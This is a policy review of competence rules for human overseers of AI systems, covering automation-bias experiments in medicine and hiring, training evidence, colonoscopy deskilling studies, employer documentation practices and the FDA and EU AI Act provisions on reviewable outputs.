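| AI Act, Article 4: support for AI literacy | Not testable | Only whether the organisation took suitable measures | What anyone knows |
| EU device rules: design suited to intended users | Partly testable | How a sample of users performs | Whether the doctor on duty is competent |
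| US mammography rules: qualifications and reading quotas | Testable | Certificates and the number of examinations read | Whether the readings were right |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2: appropriate expertise | Not testable | Only what the bank itself counts as expertise | Whether the reviewer can find a faulty model |
| FINRA's exam for staff who design trading algorithms | Testable | A score of at least 70% | Whether the person can spot a failing algorithm |
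| EU rules for algorithmic trading staff | Partly testable | Whether the firm evaluated the skills it defined | Whether it chose the right skills and a demanding test |
| US federal agencies, M-25-21: training and assessment of operators | Partly testable | Whether the agency assessed its operators | The method and the pass mark |
| Canada's directive, levels 3 and 4: completed training courses | Testable | Course records | What staff can do afterwards |
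| English health service: clinical safety officer | Partly testable | Professional registration | Whether the officer's experience suits the software |
| California's rules: knowing how to interpret the output | Partly testable | Whether the reviewer can explain a result | How good the explanation must be |
| Platform Work Directive: necessary competence | Partly testable | Performance on prepared cases | The required score |

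## What experiments show about training and expertise

A course or a licence protects people only if overseers who have it catch more of the AI's errors than those who don't. Researchers have seldom tested this directly. More often, they have given wrong advice to people who were all trained, or all untrained, and measured how much it harmed their decisions. These experiments show that wrong advice misleads people, but not whether training reduces the effect.

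### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. A randomly chosen half could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

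The physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

These averages cover all six cases, three of which were altered. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the share of correct first choices fell by about 29 percentage points in the altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

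Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained group. It therefore can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points instead of 14, or the same 14. The trial shows only that physicians were still vulnerable after a fairly long course. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same gap, since all 60 of its participants were trained.

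### Trained and untrained people compared

In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants at the Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, and gave others the same access plus a short training in how to use it. On a business problem that the researchers chose because the model tended to get it wrong, the trained consultants did worse than the untrained ones. The training mainly covered how to get good results from the tool, so it may have made the consultants more confident in it. A course on catching errors might have had a different effect.

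*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model being trained. The 141 people who did it rated their own AI literacy higher than the 133 in a control group did, with average scores of 55.2 and 51.4, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, so the exercise probably did not cause the drop. An employer that asks staff after a course how well they understand AI would get a similar self-rating, and would learn little about whether they notice wrong outputs.

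Experience with AI seems to help a little. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, those with prior AI experience switched 32.3% of the time, against 40.2% for the others. They also switched less often when they had been wrong and the AI was right, at 47.1% against 51.0%. About half of their apparent advantage could therefore be a general reluctance to switch. People with prior AI experience may also differ from others in ways that a training course would not reproduce.

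### Professionals who chose applicants with AI advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public, who served as the "applicants", did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional then chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done many sums or repaid a lot.

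About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

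Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. A rule that aims only to make overseers more sceptical would not address this, because a sceptical overseer who prefers German applicants may just override more of the recommendations for Italians.

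The experiment has limits as evidence about competence. It had no group of laypeople, so it can't show whether years in recruitment or lending helped. Doing sums is also a poor substitute for a real job. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one on the researchers' data (about 91% against 85%), so professionals who were paid by results had a financial reason to follow discriminatory advice. Real employers can create the same conflict between incentives and fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

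### Warnings and awareness of bias

A clear warning about a particular AI's bias did not protect these professionals, so a general reminder that AI can be wrong seems unlikely to do better. Kıyak and colleagues tested such a reminder on 186 fourth-year medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Each student answered three cases with two possible diagnoses each, then saw an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. Half of the design included a prominent warning to check important information, which made no difference to how students responded to the advice. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the trial measured deference rather than the ability to catch a clear error.

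*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found the same pattern across a wider set of studies. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it reviewed. One intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of the false statements they read.

Taking an implicit association test, which aims to reveal unconscious associations, modestly reduced bias in a US experiment on hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs, some of them with recommendations from a biased AI. Participants showed little bias on their own, but when the AI was severely biased, their choices followed it about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Bias was 13% lower when participants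 took the test first.

Specific information looks more useful. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people received descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. They became better at detecting errors and at relying on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. A recruiter, for example, could be told that the software misreads CVs with two columns, and would then know to check those CVs. The AI Act requires providers to supply some information of this kind, but a deployer could decide that a slide about automation bias is enough and never pass on the provider's information.

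### Practice with feedback

The feedback that the Joint Research Centre's participants wanted can make a large difference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. People answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an advisor, usually a language model, and could then change their answers. In some conditions the model always argued for the right answer, and in others always for the wrong one.

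When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. People who use a system every day without finding out how its cases turned out may therefore not learn how far to trust it.

This supports practice on cases with known answers, such as the forced error mode that Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends, as long as overseers see the answers afterwards. But such feedback mainly teaches people how reliable an advisor is overall. In the first experiment, 24 participants received correct advice four times in a row, with feedback, before the model produced an argument for a wrong answer. That argument was still significantly persuasive, though the researchers had picked the question on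 which each participant felt least confident. An overseer of a good AI system is in a similar position, because nearly all the feedback from real work will confirm that the system was right. Practice therefore needs enough planted errors to teach people what a wrong output looks like.

The participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and their four rounds of practice took minutes. These results don't show whether a recruiter would still benefit from such practice after six months.

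### Explanations and prompts to check

A more detailed display may do little to make up for limited training. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a plainer and a richer display of AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. With the richer display, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). Their sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well they told correct advice from wrong, was very low with both displays, at about 0.3 with the plainer one and 0.4 with the richer one. The richer display mostly made them more willing to agree with the AI.

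Blanchard and colleagues also report that explanations can make people rely more on the AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. Source citations and visible inconsistencies worked better, probably because people can check them quickly. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped participants follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, whereas detailed reasoning left their reliance about the same. Confidence scores can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

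The wording of a prompt also affects how accurately people judge an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think before accepting an AI's writing plan. People who had to examine the plan's assumptions judged most accurately whether it contained errors. Those who had to consider "what if" scenarios did worse than people with no prompt. An organisation that adds a mandatory prompt to its screen should test it, because even a plausible prompt may make judgments worse.

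### Experience and professional qualifications

For several years, the main evidence on expertise was a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

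| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably when the advice was misleading, but even the very experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. The three groups performed almost the same when the advice was right.

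In most later studies, expertise reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with laypeople on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time and laypeople 75.5%. This comparison roughly tests a rule requiring overseers to hold a credential, and the tutors' error rate was only 9.5 percentage points lower.

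A simulation with 20 radiology residents found a much stronger effect of training level. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for automation bias in more advanced residents compared with less advanced ones. At that ratio, if less advanced residents showed the bias in half of their decisions, more advanced residents would show it in about 8% of theirs. The sample was small, however, and the residents read text descriptions instead of images.

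Other results are less encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal disease, wrong AI guidance led examiners to switch to a wrong decision in 16.4% of cases. The rate did not differ statistically significantly between experts and non-experts. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Those who had completed their clinical training relied on the AI differently from trainees, but participants' confidence was not related to whether the AI was right.

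Professionals may also overlook problems that the AI does not flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten qualified readers from the English breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the set contained far more AI errors than a normal day would, but the result suggests that a test using only planted false alarms would leave out an important kind of failure.

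Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers said it came from an AI or a human expert. If that is right, the problem comes partly from how people take advice in general, and a course about AI would address only some of it.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Overseers may also lose professional skill while they work with AI. The best-known study of this, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after four Polish endoscopy centres introduced software that marks possible growths. The doctors found an *adenoma*, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the software was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

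That is six fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 100 examinations (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the researchers compared two three-month periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have changed for seasonal or other reasons. Sánchez therefore treats the result as an early signal that does not establish a lasting loss of skill.

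Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss of skill in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
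|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. When it was withdrawn, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients. Some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

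The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors still used AI in other examinations during the later period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The studies also counted different things, since the Norwegian measure left out growths under 5 mm. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear after the AI is removed. But an overseer normally keeps using the AI, so the Polish situation is more relevant to oversight.

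Other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over about three years, though the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, doctors who had learned with AI later performed better on their own than doctors with conventional training, but there were only six of them.

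### Which requirements the evidence supports

The requirements that are easiest to document have the least supporting evidence. The ratings below concern whether a measure helps people catch errors, and one or two good trials could change most of them.

| What a rule might require | Support | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI course | Not shown | Hardly any trials compare trained with untrained people |
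| Training on a system's known failures | Promising | Better error detection in three kinds of task |
| Awareness of automation bias | Weak | Warnings rarely change what people do |
| A professional qualification or long experience | Partial | Experts usually resist wrong advice better, but often still follow it |
| Practice with feedback | Promising | Large effects on trust, mostly in short experiments |
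| Regular work without AI | Unsettled | The colonoscopy studies conflict |

The US memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI fits this evidence fairly well, because it calls for system-specific training and an assessment of operators. The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias fits the evidence poorly, although the Act also requires providers to describe circumstances that affect accuracy. The US reading quota for mammograms would protect better against loss of skill if some of the readings had to be done without AI.

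General courses are still worth keeping, because a recruiter who does not know what a similarity score is can hardly use a list of the software's failures. But a deployer with eight hours to train each overseer would do better to spend most of them on practice with the system's own errors than on a general introduction to AI.

### Results from older and weaker AI systems

Much of this research used AI that is now out of date. The physicians in Pakistan consulted GPT-4o, the Joint Research Centre used a simple statistical model, and Dratsch and colleagues used an invented product with no AI behind it. This matters less for findings about deference, because the researchers planted the errors. A person who accepts a wrong suggestion from an invented product could also accept one from a more capable AI.

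The frequency of errors is a bigger difference. In these experiments the advice was often wrong in a quarter to a half of cases. If a very experienced radiologist performed as in Dratsch's table, they would rate 71% of mammograms correctly overall with wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, and 82% with wrong suggestions in 1% of cases. Deference therefore reduces average accuracy much less when the system is better. But the radiologist would still get more than half of the misleading cases wrong, and those are the cases that the law assigns an overseer to catch.

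Overseers of better systems get less practice at catching errors, and the errors that remain may be harder to see. A language model can also defend a wrong answer in conversation, which the software in the older studies could not do. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a model were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint. The older figures could therefore understate how often an overseer of a current system would miss an error.

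Laboratory results may exaggerate the problem in other respects, because participants have little time and no real patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real consultations and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without its help. The researchers take this as evidence against doctors simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But similar notes do not show that the doctors would have caught its mistakes. To measure that in ordinary work, a trial would have to find enough real mistakes.

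## How firms and public bodies meet the requirements in practice

Few employers will test whether their overseers catch real mistakes. An inspector is more likely to find a role description, a list of completed courses, a written procedure, a log of decisions and some meeting minutes. Most of these documents are worth keeping, but hardly any show that the overseer can do the job.

### One employer's file

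Suppose an employer uses software that marks each of 600 applications "invite" or "reject", and a recruiter confirms or overrides each recommendation. The table shows what an inspector could conclude from the documents the employer might keep.

| Document | Someone has the role | That person took a course | That person can do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed role description | Yes | No | No |
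| Certificate from a two-hour AI course | No | Yes | No |
| Score in a quiz after the course | No | Yes | Only that they know some facts |
| Written procedure for overrides | Only that the role exists | No | No |
| Log of 588 confirmations and 12 overrides | Yes | No | Not by itself |
| Minutes of a quarterly review | Yes, if they name the recruiter | No | Only if the meeting examined real errors |
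| Second recruiter's check of 60 confirmed recommendations | No | No | Yes, roughly |
| Results of a seeded-error test | No | No | Yes, for the kinds of error planted |

Even careful templates for documenting oversight tend to record training where they are meant to record ability. Gaube and colleagues' template has a heading for overseers' abilities, but in their hiring example they write under it that the manager "is trained in" assessing applicants and using the system.

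Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to develop a far more detailed compliance toolkit for recruitment software, with 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers. The questions on Article 14 cover who oversees the system, whether overseers have received documentation or training, and how the system logs overrides. None covers the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch. A question under Article 13 comes closer, because it concerns how the provider verifies that deployers interpret the output correctly. The example method is a survey after deployment, which could easily measure recruiters' confidence instead of their skill.

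The log is the most informative routine document, but it is hard to interpret. Twelve overrides in 600 decisions could mean that the software is accurate or that the recruiter hardly looks at the applications.

To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check the confirmations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of them for rubber-stamping. Suppose a second recruiter judges 60 of the 588 confirmed applications without seeing the software's recommendations, and three of the 60 recommendations turn out to be clearly wrong. That is 5%, so the first recruiter probably confirmed about 29 wrong recommendations. If 10 of the 12 overrides were justified, the recruiter caught about 10 of 39 errors, or 26%.

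With such a small sample, the true figure could be from about 11% to 62%. Even about 62% would be a poor result, and it would not have appeared in any of the other routine documents. At three minutes per application, the check takes three hours.

Some employers could also keep evidence of work that the recruiter does without the software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters at the job portal Jobindex analyse the job advertisement, assess the software's recommendations and add candidates from their own searches. A record of those searches would be better evidence of independent work than a list of confirmations, because a recruiter who only follows the software would have no such searches to record. The same paper cites research in which more experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, so years of experience are weaker evidence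 than they seem.

### What organisations report about their training

The EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (version of 31 January 2025) contains entries by 15 organisations that had signed the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the Act. Eleven were large, one was medium-sized and three had no more than 15 employees. Just before Article 4 began to apply, each explained what effect its training had had and how it monitored that effect.

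Ten of the 15 organisations kept count of participants, completed courses or hours of training, and two more planned to. The Italian telecoms company TIM reported 25,000 hours of training for 7,000 employees, or about three and a half hours each. It reported another 10,000 hours for 800 people in human resources, sales and finance, or 12.5 hours each. The human resources course covered recruiting with an AI tool. TIM gave more training to people with more specialised uses, but its figures measure only the time spent. At the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, one introductory course reached more than 1,200 employees in two sessions, which probably left little time to check what each of them had understood.

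Several organisations also counted satisfaction or use of AI as signs of success. OpenSky Data Systems, an Irish technology company, reported that employees' use of certain AI tools had risen by 65% and took this as a sign of greater confidence. Higher use is good news for an employer that mainly wants productivity, but it is an ambiguous sign for one that needs overseers, since people who trust a tool too much will also use it more.

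A few of the 15 entries went further. The German energy company EnBW reported better results in standardised tests but did not describe the tests. The insurer Generali measured how much employees' skills improved after its courses. Anekanta AI, a very small British consultancy, trained its staff to tell good outputs from bad ones and to challenge the AI's decisions, and had experienced people review its assessments before release. This was the closest any entry came to training overseers. None of the entries described testing whether staff notice wrong outputs.

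Some of the 15 may have run such a test without mentioning it. They were answering a survey about general AI literacy, and many of them said their systems were not high-risk. The health software company Dedalus, the insurer Gjensidige and the video technology company Milestone Systems did class some of their systems as high-risk, but all three said it was too early to measure the effect of their training.

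The repository has since grown to more than 40 practices. The European Commission checks that entries meet minimum criteria of transparency and reliability but does not evaluate or endorse them. An organisation that copies one is not presumed to comply with Article 4.

### What people in these organisations say

UK financial firms are much more likely to have someone in charge of AI than to understand it fully. In a 2024 survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% said they had a person accountable for their AI framework. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, while 46% said they partly understood them, largely because they used models from other companies. The firms rated themselves, so their real understanding may be lower. They also answered for the firm as a whole, so a loan officer or claims handler who sees the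 output every day may know less than the department that answered.

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a paper on software requirements, includes a survey of 15 people that found preparations for the AI Act at an early stage. Four respondents said their organisations systematically monitored developments, six said theirs were experimenting or adapting their processes, and one said their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and monitored them. The sample is too small to represent European industry, and the survey covered the Act in general rather than human oversight.

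Interviews and discussions with practitioners help explain the slow progress. Professionals quoted in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that compliance teams often lacked the technical expertise to assess AI risks, while engineers might not fully understand the legal and ethical requirements. So in the recruiter's case, the person who approves the training record may be unable to judge whether the course covered the software's actual errors. The professionals also worried that overseers would put business interests first and that companies would trust compliance tools too readily.

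*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 tools that help organisations work out their duties under the Act. Ten covered the classification of high-risk systems, but only six covered AI literacy and only five covered the deployer's obligations under Article 26. An employer could complete most of these checkers without being asked about the person who will oversee the system.

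Records can also be incomplete or out of date. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), practitioners who worked with data and models considered how they would prepare for an audit of their data. They could produce accuracy checks and some bias tests, but many said they would struggle to provide the full documentation. One could show only "what we tested last month". A human resources department that does not routinely log its decisions may find an audit even harder.

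### Courses and certificates

Neither Article 4 nor the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, requires a certificate. *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*, a blog post by the company Provimedia, quotes the Commission's questions and answers on the article: "There is no need for a certificate". Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording each measure's type, content, duration and participants. It also recommends regular evaluation, for instance of whether the training met its objectives. To follow this advice, an employer whose objective is for staff to notice CVs the software has misread would need to test that skill.

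Organisations still buy certificates because they are easy to keep on file. In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a brief for the think tank Interface, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) describe a market with "no quality floor". They argue that sellers have a strong incentive to offer courses that look compliant but little incentive to test whether anyone has learned anything. They also write that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires.

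That last criticism refers to the original Article 4. The amended version is easier to comply with, so a modest course may well satisfy it, though the amendment did not improve the courses themselves.

The UK government awards a digital badge to people who complete short courses on its free AI Skills Hub, part of a programme to train 10 million workers by 2030. The badge is meant to signal competence to any employer. It is reasonable evidence that its holder knows the basics of AI, but not that they can oversee a particular CV-screening system, which the course may never have mentioned. A certificate for a whole organisation is even weaker evidence of an individual overseer's ability. The software company Collibra reported in the EU repository that it had obtained one under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

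Velasco and colleagues would wait before introducing certificates for AI literacy, because nobody yet has a validated way to measure what workers learn. A review they cite found that existing tests were designed for students and the general public. In the meantime, they propose different records for different roles. The web version from Interface, which takes account of the amended Article 4, sets them out as follows.

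| Role | Record |
|---|---|
| Everyone who works for the organisation | Awareness training or an equivalent measure |
| People who must use AI in their jobs | Training on the specific system, with written reasons linking it to roles and risks |
| People who operate or oversee high-risk AI | An assessment of competence and a record of the assignment, reviewed at least yearly or when the system changes |

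The assessment in the last row is the scheme's only record of what a person can do. Interface does not prescribe a method for it, so an employer could still choose an easy quiz. But employers don't have to wait for a validated literacy test, because they can measure the oversight task directly by planting errors or checking past confirmations.

### Audits and enforcement

Authorities can't enforce Article 26 against the recruiter's employer until December 2027, but Article 4 already applies. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur has been responsible for enforcing Article 4 since 29 July 2026, according to the company blog 9am.works. The blog also reports that the Commission considers enforcement more likely when an incident can be traced to a lack of training.

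If authorities follow that approach, they will often examine an overseer's training records only after something has gone wrong. This is bad for the people already harmed, but it makes competence easier to examine because the authority would know which error the overseer had missed. It could then check whether the course covered that error and whether the overseer had ever had to spot a similar one. The Amsterdam appeal court came close to this in 2023, when it considered the qualifications of Uber's reviewers.

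Two audits in the United States found problems at an earlier stage. The Government Accountability Office found that the Small Business Administration had not published its required AI inventories from 2021 to 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk. Officials said this was partly because they believed the agency had no systems to report, although it was using at least one. The agency released its first public inventory in March 2026. An agency that doesn't recognise a system as AI is unlikely to give the system's overseers the training or assessment that the OMB memorandum requires for high-impact uses.

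The other audit, published by the state comptroller in December 2025, examined how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools. The law requires employers that use certain tools to obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. An authority that misses violations as easy to spot as a missing website summary will find it much harder to judge a recruiter's skill.

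### Whether records help or get in the way

Employers have good reason to start with records, because those that wait for the European standard and the Commission's guidelines will have little time to prepare. Some of the paperwork also helps overseers. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who had tried an oversight task wanted to understand clearly their role, their responsibilities and what the AI could do. A good role description and the provider's instructions would supply much of that.

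Records can also take little work to produce. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how one company checked whether it met its duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI. The team looked at its chatbot, concluded that its existing practice was sufficient, and wrote this down. This took about two hours and did not change the product. That is sensible for a duty that anyone can check by looking at a screen. The risk is that a company treats an overseer's competence the same way, by writing down that its recruiters are experienced and have taken a course.

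Companies may focus on documenting overseers' competence because, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues, authorities can observe procedure more easily than ability. The paper cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A hospital could have held complete records on all 40 clinicians despite these errors. If authorities mostly inspect records, employers have a reason to spend money on records, and *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) reports that most teams already treat compliance as a documentation exercise.

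*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance advisory firm, proposes that the software company promise by contract to pay the client if the human backup fails. Such a promise would be expensive for a company with incompetent overseers, so a client could take it as evidence of competence. The payment would have to exceed the client's loss, because some failures can never be proved. If the client could prove only half of them, full compensation would require twice the loss, and courts in some countries may refuse to enforce that. The promise would also do little for rejected applicants, who have no contract with the software company and may never learn that anything went wrong.

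Record-keeping becomes a substitute for ability mainly when nobody can use the records to check that ability. If the employer's log keeps the original CV, the software's version and recommendation, and the recruiter's decision, someone can later review a sample and estimate how many of the software's errors the recruiter missed. A list of completed courses can't be used to make that estimate.

The larger obstacle is that an employer may prefer not to know how well its overseers perform. If it runs the three-hour check and finds that its recruiter catches about a quarter of the software's errors, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use that result against it. Authorities could reduce the advantage of not checking by treating a poor result more leniently when the employer found it and acted on it, and by asking employers with no results how they know that their overseers are competent.

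## What happens when the overseer cannot evaluate the system

What an employer should do about a recruiter who misses most of the software's errors depends on why the recruiter misses them.

The recruiter may lack a skill that training could supply, such as knowing which CV layouts the software misreads. Or the recruiter may have the skill but only 40 seconds per application and no access to the original CV. Training won't fix that, but the employer could by providing more time and the CV. In the hardest case, nobody available can judge the output. If the software predicts which applicants will still be with the company in five years, based on patterns in thousands of careers, nobody can tell from a CV whether a particular prediction is right.

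An employer can separate these causes with a small test on past applications for which it knows the correct answers. It first gives the recruiter the original CVs and as much time as needed. If the recruiter now finds the errors, the problem was time or information. If not, the employer gives the same cases to its most experienced recruiter. Training might help if that person finds the errors, but probably won't if that person also misses them.

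| Cause | What could help | How the rules deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Training, practice or a different overseer | Most require competence or training |
| Too little time or information | Fewer cases, original documents, more detail from the provider | Some require information or enough staff, but none sets a minimum time per case |
| An output beyond available human judgement | A different kind of check, or not using the system | Hardly any address it expressly |

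Most of the rules are written as if an overseer who cannot evaluate a system simply lacks skill. US bank supervisors excluded generative AI from SR 26-2, leaving the systems that are hardest to evaluate for later.

### The FDA's independent review criterion

US medical device law is unusual because whether clinical software counts as a device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. A 2016 statute excludes clinical software from the definition if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision instead of directing it. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

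The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance last revised on 29 January, explains what developers should provide to meet the fourth criterion. They should state who the software is for, which patients it covers and what data it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and any missing data. The FDA expects this even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary.

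In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The doctors have enough time and training to assess the underlying studies, but the software still fails the criterion because they cannot see exactly which information it uses or which variables most influenced the recommendation. They also do not know enough about the training and validation data, such as the mix of breast densities, to judge whether the results apply to their patients.

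Software for time-critical decisions automatically fails the FDA's test of whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, because the clinician is unlikely to have time. The FDA also says that automation bias increases in urgent situations. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but it still regulates the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

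The criterion has weaknesses. It depends mainly on what the developer discloses. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can follow the explanation. Doctors can have the information and still accept wrong advice, as the trials of automation bias showed. A description of the training data helps a doctor decide whether to trust the software in general, but it helps much less in judging whether a particular recommendation is correct.

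A developer could instead object that the rule on urgency is too broad, because an alarm that applies a published sepsis formula counts as a device even if a nurse could check the formula in ten seconds. The FDA would presumably answer that nurses often won't check it in an emergency.

Software that fails the criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and its manufacturer may first need the FDA's clearance or approval. In effect, US law allows some software that clinicians cannot review and relies more on evidence about the product.

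### The AI Act's duty to suspend use

The AI Act has no rule that automatically suspends a high-risk system when its overseer cannot evaluate it. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

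A recruiter has such a reason if they see the software reject every applicant over 50. But the duty may never arise if the recruiter cannot tell good predictions from bad ones, because they then notice nothing unusual.

No article expressly covers an overseer who cannot evaluate the system, although some come close. Article 14(4)(d) allows overseers to disregard an output in a particular case, which should include a case they cannot judge, but does not require them to. If nobody has the "necessary competence" that Article 26(2) requires, a deployer arguably cannot use the system lawfully. A provider would also struggle to show that people can effectively oversee such a system, as Article 14 requires.

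These readings are inferences, and a company could reply that the Act requires only oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* concludes that whether using a system without adequate oversight breaches Article 14 depends on the case. Providers must specify oversight measures, but according to *Regulating AI Agents*, the deployer's general duty to follow the instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex ones.

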